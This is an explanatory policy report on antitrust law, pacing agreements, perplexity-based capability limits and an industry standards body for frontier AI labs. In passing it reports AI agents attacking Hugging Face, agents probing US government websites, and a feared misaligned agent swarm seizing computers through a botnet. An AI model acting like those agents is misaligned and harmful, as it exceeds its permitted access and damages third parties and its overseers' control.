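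The US government has challenged an agreement about the speed of technical progress before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the allegation. An agreement between AI labs to slow development could well be in the public interest, because it would hold back a technology that might endanger the public, whereas the carmakers allegedly held back one that protected it. However, a court may not be allowed to take that public interest into account.

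The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* makes safety agreements between labs harder to defend. The society's code of ethics banned engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A lab that said "we agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous" would be making nearly the same argument. It would do better to argue that customers can't judge a model's safety for themselves, and that a shared standard lets careful labs compete on safety.

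The penalties explain why company lawyers are cautious. Courts can fine a convicted company $100 million or more and imprison a convicted individual for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. For example, if a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $5 a month each for six months, the loss would be $300 million and the damages $900 million.

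### Four kinds of agreement

Sharing a vulnerability carries little antitrust risk. A report of a jailbreak contains nothing about prices or product plans, and the lab that receives it remains free to release whatever it likes. Similarly, the Justice Department and the FTC declared in 2014 that antitrust was not a roadblock to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. The danger is that the labs will also discuss other matters, such as a release date.

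Adopting a common safety test is a form of standard-setting, which courts generally judge under the rule of reason. Industries need shared standards, but competitors can rig them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to attend a fire-safety association's meeting and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won 394 to 390 but later lost in the Supreme Court. If a group of closed-model labs wrote a safety test that no open-weight model could pass, they would invite the same accusation, even if they thought the test was sound. Labs can reduce this risk by letting outsiders help write the test and by letting each company decide how to use its results.

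*Agreeing on a release condition* removes that last freedom. If the labs promise one another not to release any model that gives significant help with biological weapons until it has strong safeguards, they keep some products off the market, at least for a while. A court would probably look at how closely the condition fits a specific danger, whether a lab can meet it on its own, and whether all of them would have needed the safeguard anyway. A narrower condition would improve the labs' chances, but *Professional Engineers* would still be a legal obstacle.

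*Agreeing a speed limit* carries the most antitrust risk. The labs would be restraining progress in general, including on models that pose no particular danger, and customers would lose the improvements that competition produces. Just Security warns that even a co-ordinated limit on who gets early access to new models could resemble an output restraint and so be illegal *per se*. In its charter, OpenAI makes a more drastic promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project if it comes close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence) first. OpenAI made that promise alone, but carrying it out would require an agreement with a competitor.

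European Union law leads to much the same ordering. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU bans agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do it. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions and leaves real competition in place. Labs might meet those conditions with a shared test, but they would have trouble meeting the first two with a general slowdown. An American exemption wouldn't protect them in Europe.

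### Amodei's waiver and Altman's reply

Antitrust was a concern for years before it became a public dispute. In May 2024, Altman said that AI companies working together against election manipulation had to be mindful of antitrust law (Swift, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Altman says AI companies focused on elections*). On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its development. He wrote that the government need not take part in the labs' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

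Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that his policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The two positions are compatible for much of what the labs might do. Altman's position is well supported if he means sharing vulnerabilities or comparing tests. The Forum's agreement and the 2025 cross-tests went ahead without an exemption. Amodei's position is stronger if the labs want to agree on when to release models or how fast to improve them.

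Officials in Washington gave both of them little encouragement. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves. The Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors.

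### The Buist lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in the Northern District of California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies breached Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required. They seek triple damages and an injunction on behalf of subscribers nationwide. No court had certified the class by 3 October, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

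The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

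The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among competitors. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down on its own and that the companies may jointly ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even argues that AI could kill everybody if self-serving deals between companies control its safety.

The plaintiffs will find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. Companies in the same industry often say and do similar things without one, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs have had to plead more than parallel behaviour to survive a motion to dismiss. Approval of a rival's essay is weak evidence of a commitment to act. Lehane's confirmation of joint work helps them more, though he could have been describing safety research. They must also show that subscribers lost something,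 which means estimating how good the models they did not get would have been.

The suit could discourage co-operation even if it fails. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were co-ordinating, and Altman's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. A cautious lawyer would advise executives to say less in public about working together, which would leave outsiders with even less information than the Forum's reports give them.

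### The bill in Congress

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill to change antitrust law, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). A bipartisan pair introduced it in the House the same day.

The bill lists six kinds of AI security risk. They include theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of those dangers also counts, as do weaknesses that let intruders in. The bill would exempt two activities from antitrust law:

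1. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed risk, in good faith and exclusively for security.
2. Companies could agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, exclusively to reduce a listed risk, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the restriction.

So the exemption would cover not only conversations but also agreements on release conditions and perhaps even speed limits, which carry the most legal risk under current law. An earlier version that Representative Bob Latta offered as a House amendment was narrower. It would have let companies exchange information to co-ordinate "strategies" for delay, while the July text covers the agreements themselves.

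The bill's safeguards against abuse are real but differ between activities. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely for security, with no more than an "insubstantial" part of its action serving another purpose. That could be hard to prove in the case of distillation, where the commercial motive is substantial. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies only to the first activity. For joint delays, the safeguards are the purpose test, the notice and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction, including against a delay that would probably increase the overall risk.

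Companies could also start the delay as soon as they had sent the notice, without waiting for permission, and the Justice Department would have to keep the notice from the public. Secrecy makes sense when the notice describes a way to build a weapon. But a customer might never learn that the labs had agreed to withhold a product, and so could hardly sue over it. A short public summary of each restriction would fix most of this problem.

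Google was the only frontier developer among the endorsers listed in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), which also included safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. The House and Senate versions both went to the judiciary committees. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* still lists the Senate bill in committee, and neither chamber appears to have voted on the legislation. Senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage of that year's negotiations, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

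### Is an exemption necessary?

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether competing labs that slow down or co-ordinate releases for safety need special protection from antitrust law. Most of the answers in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption and welcomed guidance from the agencies. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that legislation would soon become obsolete as technology changed, whereas agencies could easily withdraw guidance. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit co-ordination. The Chamber did not name the respondents or count their answers, so the report is useful for its arguments but is weak evidence of how common each view is among antitrust experts.

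In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The case for an exemption is that antitrust law already allows some information sharing, but the labs' lawyers won't let anyone do it. Just Security argues that researchers may need to work with a competitor at short notice, while antitrust analysis depends on the facts and takes time. The article isn't a neutral source, because it was written by people from the Law Reform Institute, which drafted an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. But Meserole's testimony about distillation supports its argument, and so does the history of cybersecurity. The agencies' reassuring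 statement of 2014 left enough doubt that Congress passed an explicit exemption for sharing information about cyber threats the next year. That law is temporary, and in November 2026 banks and utilities were asking Congress to extend its protections to 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*.

Labs can reduce their legal risk without a new law by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or by asking the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the agencies promised answers within seven days, and the Justice Department quickly cleared a group of medical distributors to work together on supplies. A letter covering a standing arrangement, such as a permanent channel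 for reporting jailbreaks, would spare researchers from asking each time.

Joint research ventures can register under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge them under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses. The Act suits formal projects better than urgent phone calls between labs. The antitrust agencies could also issue general guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement.

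None of these routes can stop a private plaintiff like Buist from suing, because an agency's opinion binds only the agency. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can offer more protection. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies to deal with a threat to national defence, and companies that follow the agreement's terms gain a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for medical supplies in 2020. An administration worried about distillation could try the same approach with AI labs now, but the current administration has shown no interest in helping the labs to slow down.

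Quick, specific guidance would probably be enough for labs to share information about flaws and compare tests, and they could do more of this than they do now even without it. But they need a statute to agree on when to release models or how fast to develop them, unless the government sets the limit itself, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

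## Agreements between labs to slow down

An agreement between labs to slow down would aim at pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Pacing faces the same collective-action problem as a lone pause. All the labs might prefer a slower race, but each may do better by leaving the slowing to others. Even if Congress exempted the labs from antitrust law, each would still have this commercial reason to break the agreement.

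### A race between two labs

A simple game with invented numbers shows when an agreement would hold. Two labs each choose to pace or to race. If they choose the same, they split a prize of 100 evenly. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The risk of disaster is 2% if neither races, 18% if one does and 20% if both do. In a disaster nobody collects the prize and each lab loses an amount L. So a lab's expected payoff is

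(1 − risk) × share − risk × L.

With L = 50, for example, a lone racer expects 0.82 × 80 − 0.18 × 50 = 56.6.

| What the labs do | Disaster risk | Payoffs if L = 50 | Payoffs if L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 2% | 48 each | 45 each |
| One races | 18% | Racer 56.6, pacer 7.4 | Racer 29.6, pacer −19.6 |
| Both race | 20% | 30 each | 0 each |

When L is 50, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other lab does. If the other lab paces, a lab gets 56.6 by racing and 48 by pacing. If the other lab races, it gets 30 by racing and 7.4 by pacing. Both labs therefore race and get 30 each, although they would have got 48 each if both had paced.

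When L, the loss a lab fears, is 200, the lab does better to pace if it is sure its rival will pace (45 against 29.6) and to race if it is sure its rival will race (0 against −19.6). Mutual pacing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each lab believes about the other. On these numbers, a lab should pace if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is above 56%. Mutual pacing becomes stable once L passes about 104, slightly more than the whole prize. Pacing is the better choice regardless of what the rival does only if L is more than 1,180.

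A penalty can change the labs' choices even when L is only 50. If a regulator imposes a penalty of 10 on any lab that races, a lone racer gets 46.6, less than the 48 it would get by pacing with its rival, so mutual pacing is stable. But mutual racing is stable too, because a lab facing a racing rival gets 20 by racing and only 7.4 by pacing. Pacing is the better choice only if a lab is more than 90% sure that its rival will pace. With a penalty of 25, a lone racer gets 31.6 and two racers get 5 each, so pacing is always best. These figures assume that the regulator catches every violation. If it caught only half, it would need a penalty of 50 for the same effect.

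Verification is enough for labs that would willingly slow down if they knew their rivals were doing the same. Labs that gain from racing even against a careful rival also need to face a penalty, and a small penalty works only if they already trust each other. It is hard to tell which description fits the real labs. Their leaders talk about disaster as though the loss from it (L) would be enormous, but a company can't lose more than it owns, so its own L may be far smaller than the public's.

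The labs in this game choose only once, but real labs choose again with every new model. Suppose the labs with L = 50 played many rounds, and each raced from then on if a rival raced. A lab that cheated would gain 8.6 once and lose 18 in every later round. Pacing could then hold without a penalty, provided that the labs could see what their rivals were doing and that no single round decided the contest. The game also leaves out additional labs, differences in skill, intermediate speeds and disagreement about the risks. The people who would suffer in a disaster have no say in the game. It also assumes that one racer is nearly as dangerous as two, so a single lab that refuses to join undoes most of the benefit.

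*Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which several teams of differing skill compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much each would dislike seeing another win. It also grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to sacrifice safety. This complicates any agreement that requires labs to publish measures of capability. The case for verification still holds, because a lab can learn whether a rival keeps its safety promises without learning how good the rival's models are.

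### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. His other reason was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR's study of Anthropic later supported his point about acceleration, but the botnet forecast is much more speculative.

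Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do these things, which gives researchers something to work on. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time to improve alignment.

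His plan has three steps, which the labs and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, a step that Anthropic has already begun.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to co-ordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

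In game-theoretic terms, embedded evaluators verify compliance, and each company knows from the agreement what the others are supposed to do. The plan is weaker on penalties, which would have to come from legislation.

For the international step, he ranked possible agreements from easiest to hardest (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and setting a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. The hardest would be "full pacing", in which governments substantially limited the overall rate of AI development.

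Altman welcomed the plan. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too. He wrote that progress would continue to be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring take significant resources. In this version, labs would slow down mostly as a by-product of doing safety work properly, so a lab that found more efficient ways to do that work might hardly slow at all.

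*Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Musk and Hassabis also backed a co-ordinated slowdown that weekend. More than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement endorsing one. Musk's support matters because his company is outside the Frontier Model Forum, so it is the American developer most likely to stay out of an agreement. But his endorsement commits him to very little until somebody proposes a specific limit.

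### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that frontier labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and show that their safeguards work before going past each limit. The labs could raise the limits as they became more confident in safety, security and alignment, and as people's own capabilities grew. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and they think every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same.

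OpenAI would keep its proposed limits on superintelligence even if alignment succeeded. It argues that a perfectly aligned system that was "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This goes further than the usual argument for pacing, which is that alignment research needs time to catch up.

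Amodei's second step would limit the rate of progress, while OpenAI's plan would let labs advance as fast as they liked until they reached a capability limit, and would then make them wait. OpenAI's limit might be easier to check, because an auditor would only need to know how capable a model is and not how quickly it got there. But it requires a measure of capability that all the labs accept.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

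Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

Suppose a model reads a four-word sentence one word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next word before each one appears. It gives the four words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

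Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. In bits, the loss is 2 for the first model (because 2² = 4) and 1 for the better one. Researchers measure the loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning, which comes later, uses rewards to teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

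Pachocki proposes that labs agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they reach a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. He published OpenAI's loss figures as a start. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for many possible pacing regimes.

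An agreement based on perplexity has a clear advantage over the obvious alternative, a cap on computing power. Labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same computers. A cap on computing power would miss those gains, but a model's perplexity reflects them because it falls when the training method improves. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, far below outside estimates.

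### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

It misses what models learn after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with each model's score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

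| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable. Loss also fails to track capability across three versions of Claude Sonnet, which have almost identical losses but scores that rise from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from OpenAI's data that the company's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of its progress came from other sources.

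This objection is right, but a perplexity cap could still slow the labs considerably. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer, especially if a cap stops labs from improving models by lowering perplexity. Labs would then put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the cap would probably slow progress by less.

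Kaplan's next objection is that labs could cheat. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises his argument in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a lab could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. In the four-word example, a lab could train its model to avoid one of the words, lowering that word's probability from 1/4 to 1/1,024. The perplexity would rise from 4 to 16, although the model might be just as useful as before.

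Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that auditors who could read the training code and data would catch crude tricks for getting around a perplexity limit, such as a model that never uses the letter Z. They are less sure about subtler ones, such as changing how text is divided into pieces or training the model for something other than predicting the next word. A lab might have an honest reason to do either.

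Finally, Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would push labs to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is the most worrying of his objections, because a poorly designed limit could make models more dangerous.

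Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. The two labs disagree less than the headlines suggest, since Pachocki also wanted "other measurements" and had listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his own proposal.

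Pachocki acknowledged that publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, which is the kind of information that increases the danger in *Racing to the precipice*. The added danger is probably small because rivals can already test each other's released models, but it would be a stronger concern if a lab published exactly how close it was to overtaking the leader. The figures also give the public rare evidence of how quickly unreleased models are improving.

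### Trump, Sacks and China

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the chief executives endorsed one. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, and he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he considered the warnings exaggerated. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that his allies called the labs' concerns overblown or self-serving.

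Sacks defended the policy of minimal regulation that weekend. Public alarm had surged after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could end the world if it grew out of control. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley said that Coxon had co-ordinated with non-profit groups that many Republicans regard as hostile to the industry. Coxon said he had acted on his own, but the dispute has no bearing on whether the labs should slow down.

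Later that month Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information on AI dangers. The two governments also took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei applauded. But Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

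Competition from China is a stronger objection to pacing than the claim that the dangers won't materialise. A Chinese lab outside an American agreement would be in the position of the lone racer in the game, who takes most of the prize while the risk stays at 18%. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown would need so much co-operation between companies and countries that it was "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggested that governments hold AI companies responsible for the risks they create, or limit their access to the electricity and water that data centres need.

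But the game treats the two labs as equals, whereas American companies are ahead. Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month one. If Trump is right that the lead is large, slowing down would do less harm to it than he suggests. A pause of several years would outlast a lead of this size, so it would need China's agreement.

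Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compares an international speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison fits the incentives better than it fits verification, because satellites could count missile silos, but nobody can yet tell from outside a data centre what a lab is training there. He also wants the US to keep its export controls, which could protect some of its lead while American labs slow down.

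### Who gains from pacing

In the game with L = 50, an agreement to pace raises each lab's payoff from 30 to 48. Companies that fix prices also benefit from their agreements, so outsiders have reason to ask who loses from this one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. Amodei wants the government to require practices that Anthropic has already adopted, and he was not worried enough to delay the company's IPO. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a handful of labs in one country would set the limits for everyone.

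Gomez has an interest too, because a shared limit could stop a smaller company from catching up. But his point about who writes the rules holds even if the leading labs are sincere, and a cap that applied equally to every lab would tend to keep the leading labs ahead. Governments could address much of this objection by setting the limit themselves or by giving smaller developers and other countries a say in it.

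How much the leading labs would lose by slowing down is less clear than either side suggests. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). One day's trading proves little, but it counts against the idea that investors always punish a company for slowing down, and it fits Karpf's suspicion that caution can be good business.

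### Too little to matter?

Other critics think the labs' proposals are far too weak. Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, co-wrote the analysis of OpenAI's perplexity limit with Larsen and others. They considered a simple version in which labs train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build still smarter systems despite the limit.

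They also warn about an overhang, a stock of progress that labs have made but not used. Researchers keep finding better training methods while a cap is in force. If the labs lift the cap, or one of them breaks it, those methods could quickly return capabilities to near the original trend. If someone steals the methods in the meantime, they could speed up another programme. Almost any way of slowing AI has this problem. For example, labs that lend their computers to safety teams can later take them back.

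Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the perplexity limit. They argue that an overhang is worse than no limit only if the later surge does more harm than the extra time did good, and that the labs might raise the limit gradually or never. They would like the limit much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods, and they point out that Pachocki named nobody to judge compliance. Their argument is a good answer to people who would reject a limit because it is weak. But it depends on the labs using the extra time for safety, and on the first limit making stricter ones easier to agree on.

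### What the labs have slowed

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) sarcastically suggested that Altman could do something about it himself. OpenAI had already stopped training twice. It halted development in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had moved resources towards safety. In late September it paused training of its latest models, after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

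These pauses were responses to particular failures rather than an industry-wide slowdown. They also had no obvious effect on OpenAI's progress. The loss figures it published in November show a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further improvement in its next internal model. Outsiders cannot tell how much more progress it would have made without the pauses.

Anthropic's six-week delay is closer to pacing, because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to safety projects, including alignment. The transfer may matter more than the delay, because a delay alone only slows work on capabilities, while the transfer also adds staff to safety work.

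Each lab made these decisions alone, and no two labs have announced a common limit. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest when they exchanged loss curves within two weeks of each other. Only the shapes of those curves can be compared, because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data for all the frontier labs, which would give them a common scale for setting a limit.

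## Industry bodies that police their own members

A self-regulatory body is an organisation run or funded by an industry that sets rules for its members and checks their compliance. Larsen and colleagues suggest that a third party keep a common test for all the frontier labs, which would be one job of such a body. If members agreed to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, a complete body would specify the test and the result a model needs, accredit outside auditors competent to run the test, and inspect members to see whether they ran it. It would discipline a member that skipped the test, perhaps with a fine, and expel one that refused to pay.

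Expulsion matters more than its place at the end of that list suggests. A company that can leave freely will never pay a fine larger than its membership is worth. In Ayres and Braithwaite's calculation, this caps the penalty F at V, the value of membership, so the company gains by breaking a rule when

C > p × min(F, V).

Suppose a rule costs a lab $50 million to follow, and an industry body detects half of all breaches and fines each one $1 billion. If the lab can't do business without membership, its expected penalty is $500 million and it complies. If membership is worth only $60 million to the lab, it would quit rather than pay the fine, so its expected penalty is $30 million even if the fine is raised, and it breaks the rule.

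### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The AI industry would pay most of the cost so that the body could afford expert staff and the computing power for large-scale tests. He told Axios that most of its board members should be independent (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

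The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, whether it was open or closed and whichever country it came from. At first, its developer would voluntarily submit it, up to 30 days before release, to be tested for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Labs would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train a model to pass. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also co-ordinate a slowdown.

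The plan won support from people who seldom agree. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers, and Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. Sacks saw merit in it as a better option than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory system. Hassabis gave no date for that change and no measure of "effective and robust", so labs that liked the voluntary stage could argue for a long time that the tests weren't ready.

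### How a federal plan became a private one

Most of what is known about the next two months comes from unnamed sources. Three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that oversees FINRA. The sources said the plan was meant partly to satisfy labs that had complained about the government's improvised restrictions on their models.

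Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, two people who had seen a draft told The Information for *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By 28 August it had reportedly stalled (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). Accounts of the reason differ in emphasis but could both be true. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays that the order lacked support inside the administration, while *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李) relays that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed it. Politico reported that Zuckerberg also raised his concerns with Trump by telephone in mid-August. According to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* (2026), the two options remaining in early September were a FINRA-style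 body and a voluntary ratings scheme like Hollywood's, both run by industry.

According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. The three had been talking since before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed part of this on the record on 15 September, saying it was working with the other two on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

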